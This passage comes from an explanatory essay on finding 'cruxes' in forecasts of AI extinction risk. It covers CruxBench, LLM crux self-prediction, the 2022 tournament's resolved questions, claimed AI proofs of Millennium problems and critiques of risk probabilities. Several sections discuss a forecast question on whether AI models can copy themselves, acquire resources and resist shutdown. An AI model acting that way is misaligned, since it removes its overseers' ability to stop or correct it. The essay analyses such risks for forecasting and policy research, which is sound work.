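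A poor question can also score well by chance. Another market was on whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. When the group announced its return, GPT-5.4's question about formal talks to restart its activities scored 0.50 bits. Llama 3.3's question about whether the members would make any public statement about their plans scored the same, although a statement that they were retiring would also have counted as a yes.

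Dai and colleagues then tested whether better questions help other forecasters. Three smaller language models predicted the outcome of each market, first from the news alone and then with one crux and its eventual answer. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes improved the forecasters' score from 0.198 to 0.176. In pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the forecasters gave the higher probability to the one that happened 73% of the time, up from 69%.

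Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, and those from models with higher benchmark scores generally helped more. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as its cruxes helped only a little. They often concerned announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without providing much evidence about what will happen.

This test gave the forecasters an answer they could not have known at the time, which the researchers call unrealistic. It shows that knowing the answer to a good crux is useful, and that some models choose more useful cruxes than others. It does not show that forecasters improve by just thinking about a crux, which is all they can do until it is answered.

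CruxBench would also be hard to apply to human extinction. It needs an ultimate question that resolves soon and a market with enough trading for its price to be informative. A market price combines many traders' views, so it hides disagreement just as a panel's average does. A question could move the price without bringing any two traders' views closer together.

### Whether a model can predict its own cruxes

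*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can reliably say what their forecasts depend on. When a model makes the same forecast many times, its reasoning will vary. The paper defines a crux as a question on which these separate runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

The researchers used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. Before the tournament, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, wrote three scouting reports on each team, then forecast each game nine times, using a different pair of reports each time. The researchers had it compare every pair of runs, 36 for each game, and list the factual questions on which the two runs differed. Separately, they gave the model all the reports and asked it to predict where its forecasts would disagree.

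The researchers took 25 questions from each list, mixed them together and grouped those that meant the same thing. On average, 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists. When they kept the groups but shuffled which list each question belonged to, the figure was 39.2%. In a second test, with 15 questions from Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% before shuffling and 70.9% after.

The shuffle shows how much two lists would overlap by chance if they were random samples from the same pool. This is a much higher standard than guessing, since a list of questions about cooking would have shared no groups at all. The model's predicted cruxes matched less often than the shuffle, which means that they were a different kind of question from those on which the runs disagreed.

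For example, for a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted disagreement about whether free throws would be decisive, but its runs actually differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predictions were usually less specific than the actual differences, which explained only part of the gap. Asking for more specific predictions reduced the gap from about 25 percentage points to 16, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The real overlap stayed at about 17%. Three other model families showed a gap in the same direction.

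Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance. In the basketball test, cruxes from a single run overlapped with the rest by 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling. In the Metaculus test, they did about as well as the shuffle. Cruxes from a single run still missed many of the disagreements that appeared across all the runs, so Reber and colleagues recommend comparing many runs when a decision is important.

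It is less clear how much the missed cruxes matter. Every question counted equally, whether or not its answer would have changed the forecast. Some disagreements may exist only because one scouting report included a fact that another left out. In the Metaculus test, the model predicting the cruxes had not seen the web pages used for the forecasts. Another language model classified questions as equivalent or not, and nobody compared its classifications with human judgments. The researchers point out that the predicted cruxes were sensible questions, and many may have been relevant to the outcome.

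This does not show that human experts are equally bad at naming their cruxes. Reber and colleagues tested no people, and could not have run the same test on them, because an expert cannot form an opinion on the same question from scratch nine times. The nine runs are more like nine analysts who have read different reports, and predicting where those analysts will disagree is a different task from saying what would change your own mind.

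Their definition of a crux also leaves out beliefs that never vary. If all nine runs assumed that Iowa State's best player was fit, his fitness would not count as a crux, even if an injury would have reversed every forecast. Among people, such beliefs are often the most important. A facilitator could ask Ash, the skeptic in the 2023 study who thought extinction depended on robotics, to imagine being wrong about that.

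Experts can still be wrong about what would change their minds, as the concerned group's reactions to policymakers' growing interest in AI suggested in 2023. A proper test would record the cruxes experts name, wait for them to be resolved, and check whether the experts' estimates change as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this with the superforecasters who scored their questions, but the first of those questions do not resolve until 2030.

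## Whether finding cruxes improves later estimates

A crux session can help the two sides understand each other better, agree more, make more accurate estimates, or choose better questions to investigate, but success at one does not guarantee success at another. In the 2023 study, most participants could summarize the other side's arguments, yet the two groups barely converged. Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed about their data, but a reanalysis still moved the point at which happiness levels off. In CruxBench, the answer to a well-chosen question made forecasts more accurate without any debate.

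People who will act on an estimate care most about its accuracy, but nobody can measure accuracy on U before 2100. Researchers can test crux-finding only on questions that resolve sooner, and then ask whether skill on those questions is evidence of accuracy on U.

### What an experiment has to separate

Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 80% and 20%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (the squared errors of their probabilities) are 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34. If they had talked first and both settled on 50%, each would have scored 0.25. The averages are the same if the event doesn't happen, so the pair's average score improves by 0.09 either way, even if they only split the difference.

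Anyone who had averaged the two original estimates would already have had the 50%. An experiment should therefore compare people's estimates after a discussion with the average of their estimates before it, and not just with each person's own earlier estimate. Suppose the two forecasters instead find a crux, look up the answer and both move to 70%. If the events that they rate this way happen 70% of the time, their average score will be:

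0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

That is better than the 0.25 they could have had by averaging, and the improvement comes from what they learned.

Three common ways of organizing group forecasts mix these effects. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see their colleagues' answers and reasons, and answer again, often over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), people research a question, make a private estimate, discuss the question as a group, and make a second private estimate. The organizers then combine the second estimates. In forecasting teams, members share information and argue about a long series of questions.

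None of these procedures has a separate step in which people say what would change their minds and then investigate it, though cruxes may come up in any of them. If a Delphi panel or a team makes better estimates than people who work alone, the reason could be extra time, a second attempt, new facts or simple averaging. The result would therefore support the procedure as a whole, not the search for cruxes in particular.

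Researchers would need at least three groups, with the same reading and the same amount of time, to isolate the effect of searching for cruxes. One would work alone, one would discuss the questions freely, and one would discuss them by looking for cruxes. CFAR's experiment with half a workshop had something like the last two groups, but it measured how well people resolved disagreements, not whether their views became more accurate. The reciprocal scoring experiment that preceded the 2022 tournament measured accuracy against a control group, but it tested a way of rewarding forecasters rather than the search for cruxes.

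Such an experiment would also need many questions. Suppose that looking for cruxes improves the average Brier score by 0.01, and that the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. The experiment would need almost 800 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the improvement were 0.02, about 200 would be enough. A two-month project with a few dozen questions, most of which resolve in 2030, could not detect either improvement.

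A recent Delphi study of AI risk produced forecasts that people can check later. According to the trade publication IDM, researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. When the experts assumed that people would take cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell for all 24 risks but stayed above 5%.

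These figures imply that catastrophes should be fairly common. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance and the other six at least a 5% chance, the expected number that cause a catastrophe by 2030 is at least:

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

This holds even if the risks are related, though a single disaster could count under several headings. In 2030, researchers can test the panel's accuracy by comparing its forecasts with what happened. To find out whether the second and third rounds of Delphi made the experts more accurate, they would also have to score the first-round forecasts.

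### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had no group that skipped the debates, so it cannot show what they did for accuracy. But it can show whether people's short-range accuracy helps us decide whose view of U to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores for 38 questions that had answers by 2025, out of 172. (The larger number presumably counts a question with several deadlines more than once.)

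Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

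| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, ten years too late, and the experts expected it in 2030, five years too late. The experts' estimate of 8.6% was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

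By Bayes' rule, each of these results favors the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of between two and four. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four at once. The combined evidence is therefore probably much closer to one result's worth than to four, and weaker than the ratio of about 65 to one that we would get by multiplying the factors.

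Results on the other questions make it less clear whether the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk also deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tons that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate only where change was fast.

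Such differences largely cancel out in the overall scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions favored these rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

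In the 2023 study's argument about worldviews, skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption would have led to good forecasts across the 38 questions overall, but bad ones on AI. The scores therefore don't settle the two sides' disagreement about whether to treat AI as one more technology or as an exception.

Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, the largest gain from any method in these results. Medians require no discussion, so any claim that crux-finding improves accuracy should be judged against them. Even the medians showed only weak signs of beating a forecast of no change, and no signs of beating a forecast that extended the trend.

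The institute also found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. With 169 participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. But a correlation of 0.15 would account for only about 2% of the variation in people's estimates, which is too little to determine whose estimate to use.

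This is limited evidence for two reasons. The accuracy scores cover bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging AI risk. The questions also covered only about three years. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

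The tournament could support a more direct test of whether persuasion makes forecasts more accurate, because participants gave forecasts before and after they debated. On questions that have since resolved, researchers could count how often people who moved toward the other group got closer to the right answer. They would have to compare these people with others who changed their forecasts without much debate, since everyone also had more time and more news.

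### The 2023 cruxes in late 2026

Most of the questions from the 2023 study are open until 2030. The table gives each group's median forecasts for four of them.

| Question | Chance of "yes": concerned / skeptical | Concerned: U if "yes" / "no" | Skeptical: U if "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
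| AI reliably writes long programs without bugs | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI plays a large part in costly cyberattacks, and a breach injures many people | 20% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The mathematics question asks whether an AI system will be responsible for solving any unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, any unsolved Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. Rosenberg and colleagues count an AI system as responsible if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judges that people identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

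On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Millennium problem that asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents working at once found a case in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after they had solved a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups.

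This human help probably would not disqualify the result, because the question only requires that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces. The proof's correctness matters more. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported the problem as solved, but in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper.

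In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The article also says OpenAI later claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI had not published that 1,147-page proof, so outsiders could not check it.

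On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that he did not yet fully understand. The mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain the proof was correct. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. That article says nobody outside the team had reported doing so, while Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof.

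The Clay Institute's standard is stricter than the study's. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the institute will consider awarding a prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance. The 2023 question does not mention the prize, so its panel could say "yes" much sooner. The question remains unresolved until the panel is satisfied that at least one solution is correct and that an AI system supplied the key pieces, but a "yes" now looks likely.

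The skeptics' median forecast for a "yes" was twice the concerned group's, so a "yes" would count slightly in the skeptics' favor. It would also be one of the most remarkable AI achievements of 2026, but it should have almost no effect on either group's estimate of U, which makes the question nearly worthless as a crux. The median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried after a "yes" than after a "no", and the median skeptic expected to be slightly more worried.

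That conclusion depends on what people pictured in 2023. They gave one estimate for a "yes" at any time before 2030. Someone who put the chance at 10%, spread evenly over the period, would have put the chance of a "yes" by September 2026 at about 5%. An early "yes", perhaps with several famous problems solved within three months, is more surprising than a single solution in 2029, and might reasonably change their risk estimate more than they had said it would.

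The METR question, on autonomous replication, was the best convergent crux, and its criteria are demanding. For the answer to be yes, METR or a project with similar goals must establish that the most advanced AI models can make detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help, can acquire the resources they need to run, and can resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. The evaluators must see these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. If several projects reach different conclusions, a panel decides what the majority believe.

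The question can resolve "yes" as soon as an evaluator concludes that a model has all three abilities, but it can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030. A model that copies its own files in a laboratory would not be enough for a "yes", nor would one that briefly escapes from a test but can't pay for computers to run on. A warning that a model might soon have all three abilities would not count either. The evaluators set their own standard for "effective", so two careful groups could test the same model and disagree.

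The coding question is whether an AI will, before 2030, reliably write programs longer than 10,000 lines with no bugs. Its detailed rules come from Metaculus. A company's statement that AI writes most of its software would not be enough for a yes, because programmers may have corrected the code. One flawless program would not be enough either, because it would not show that the AI could do it again. Code that passes a set of tests may still have bugs that the tests missed.

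Both groups thought a "yes" was more likely than not. The median concerned participant would put U at 16% after a "no", compared with 25% after a "yes". The median skeptic would give the same estimate after either answer.

**Cyberattacks.** The fourth question requires that at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 rely on AI, and that a security breach has killed or injured at least 100 people. Even a major attack in 2026 could not settle the first part, because the list of the ten most expensive attacks can change until the end of 2029, and the cost of an attack may not be clear for some time afterward.

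Combining the two parts also makes the result less informative. Suppose the first has a 90% chance and the second an independent 20% chance. The question would then have an 18% chance of a "yes", and a "no" would usually mean only that too few people were hurt, even if AI had transformed cybercrime. The median participant in each group would learn almost nothing about U from the answer. Asking the two parts separately could give a better crux by showing whether either one matters.

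### Whether people change their minds as they predicted

If people's conditional forecasts accurately predict how they will react to evidence, researchers can identify important evidence in advance and watch for it. The 2023 study gave an early reason to doubt such forecasts. Some concerned participants lowered their estimates after policymakers took an interest in AI, although they had expected particular policies to make little difference.

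The METR question had two versions. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that the evaluators would find the three abilities, and put U at 20% if they did and 12% if they did not. In the hour-long version, the chance was 25%, and U was 25% if they did and 22.8% if they did not. The gap between the two estimates of U shrank from eight points to about two, though the wording also differed slightly. A researcher who resurveyed these participants in 2030 would have to decide which version's predictions to judge them by.

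Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each group should expect the other to learn, by combining each group's probability of a "yes" with the other group's conditional estimates. If the concerned group is right about how likely the METR finding is, the METR question's median value of information for the skeptics is about 120 times as high as the skeptics expect, and the question rises from eighth to second among their most informative. The skeptics expect the concerned group to learn about twice as much from the coding question as the concerned group itself expects to. The two groups could use these differences to bet on how surprised the other side will be.

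Such a bet would require asking the same people again. One of the study's questions already requires a 2030 survey of the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. The question will resolve "yes" if their median estimate of AI risk has reached at least 5%, up from 0.38% in 2022. But that survey alone could not show why their estimates had changed.

Comparing different panels is even less useful. The MIT panel thought many AI catastrophes more than 10% likely by 2030, while the experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. The panels had different members, and the MIT panel's definition of a catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, a tiny fraction of the harm in an extinction. The gap between their estimates therefore doesn't show that experts had become much more worried. Questioning the same experts repeatedly would help more, and the Forecasting Research Institute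 now does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

Timing would still be a problem. In an invented example, Priya puts U at 25% in 2023 and expects to lower it to 20% if an AI solves a Millennium problem. An AI then solves one, and in 2027 she puts U at 30%. She may have misjudged her reaction, or the solution may have impressed her more because it came early. The solution may also have lowered her estimate by as much as she predicted, while other news raised it by more.

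Researchers could separate these explanations by asking Priya for new conditional forecasts shortly before the panel rules on the mathematics question and for her estimate of U soon afterward. But if the proof had been in the news for months, she would probably have changed her estimate long before the ruling. CruxBench had the same problem with the Louvre suspects, because the market price moved before the charges came. A crux is easiest to test when the answer comes suddenly and on a known date, as with the result of a scheduled evaluation.

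Even if Priya predicted her own reactions perfectly, that would show only that she is consistent. She could react exactly as she said she would and be wrong both times. Consistency still helps a government or research funder choose what to investigate, because they can find out which results would change experts' advice before paying for the research.

### The objection that these probabilities have no valid basis

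Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", think governments should not rely on estimates of U at all. They published their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and later reposted it because such estimates had become more influential. They argue that the numbers "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification", but they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

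They do not oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and thinks it extremely valuable, and both accept forecasts of existential risk as academic work and as something companies might use in private decisions. They object to basing public policy on these forecasts, because a democratic government owes people a justification they can examine when it limits what they may do, for instance by restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. If the justification is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where it came from.

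Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic in three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by offering a subjective estimate. Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. They place events on a spectrum, with coin tosses at one end, then car accidents, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, then political events such as a country leaving the eurozone. Human extinction from AI is far beyond these. People have compared it with the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

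Their example of deduction comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes works out that a suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and from this theory he calculates exactly a two-thirds chance of catching him. For asteroid impacts, theory and past observations together support an estimate of existential risk, because the system is purely physical. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop.

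The results of the 2022 tournament give this objection some support. People usually trust a subjective estimate because of the forecaster's record, but forecasters with high estimates of long-term risk were about as accurate on short-range questions as those with low estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and colleagues in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some kinds of questions, though they were much less accurate than over short periods. That result is encouraging, but 25 years is only about a third of the time from 2023 to 2100.

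One reply is that cruxes connect these probabilities to events that we can check. If Ana says that U is 10% and gives a chance for the METR finding, part of her reasoning is open to a test by 2030. The question is how large a part. For the median concerned participant, the formula for combining conditional forecasts gives:

0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 22.8% = 23.4%

About 17 of these 23 points come from futures in which METR never finds the three abilities. In those futures, this participant still puts U at 22.8%, and almost nothing about that number has been tested. If METR does find them, we learn that the event happened, but not whether 25% is the right estimate afterward. The result tests only the estimated chance of the crux, so how much the crux changes the chance of extinction remains a matter of judgment.

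A much stronger crux would make the reply more convincing. The imaginary Bob would abandon nearly all of his 40% if AI failed to cause transformative growth by 2030, and everybody could observe whether it had. The typical participant in the 2023 study had no question with an observable answer that would change their estimate so much.

Earthquake experts also estimate the likelihood of events that they have never recorded at a given site. They use a formula that links the frequency of small earthquakes to the frequency of large ones, along with records of small earthquakes that accumulate every year. These records can expose a bad estimate of the formula's inputs, though they can't prove that the formula holds for the largest earthquakes. Researchers on AI risk can also collect records of small events, such as test results and minor accidents, but they have no agreed formula for estimating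 the risk of a catastrophe from them. Conditional forecasts record the informal formula that each person uses.

Repeated elicitation could improve on this. When one crux resolves, forecasters can give new estimates that depend on how the next one resolves, and each stage adds to the record of who predicted events correctly, and with which arguments. By 2040, enough cruxes might have resolved to show whether people who reason from theory forecast AI better than those who rely on past rates of change. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that policymakers are already using the estimates.

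Another reply is that a government that ignores the estimates is still judging the risk, since doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or beyond its control. This is true, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. It is a reason to prefer policies that look sensible over a wide range of estimates. Some of the 2023 skeptics reasoned this way. Gus regarded a 1% risk as high, and another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance.

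Cruxes can also support a policy that doesn't depend on U. A government could announce that a developer must keep a model off the open internet if independent evaluators find that it can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The restriction would last until the evaluators approve new safeguards. Officials could explain the rule by citing the test and what such a model could do. People who reject every estimate of extinction risk could still accept the rule, because a program that nobody can switch off might do serious damage long before it threatened everyone. Critics could argue that the test is bad or the restriction too burdensome, and both sides could examine the evidence for those claims.
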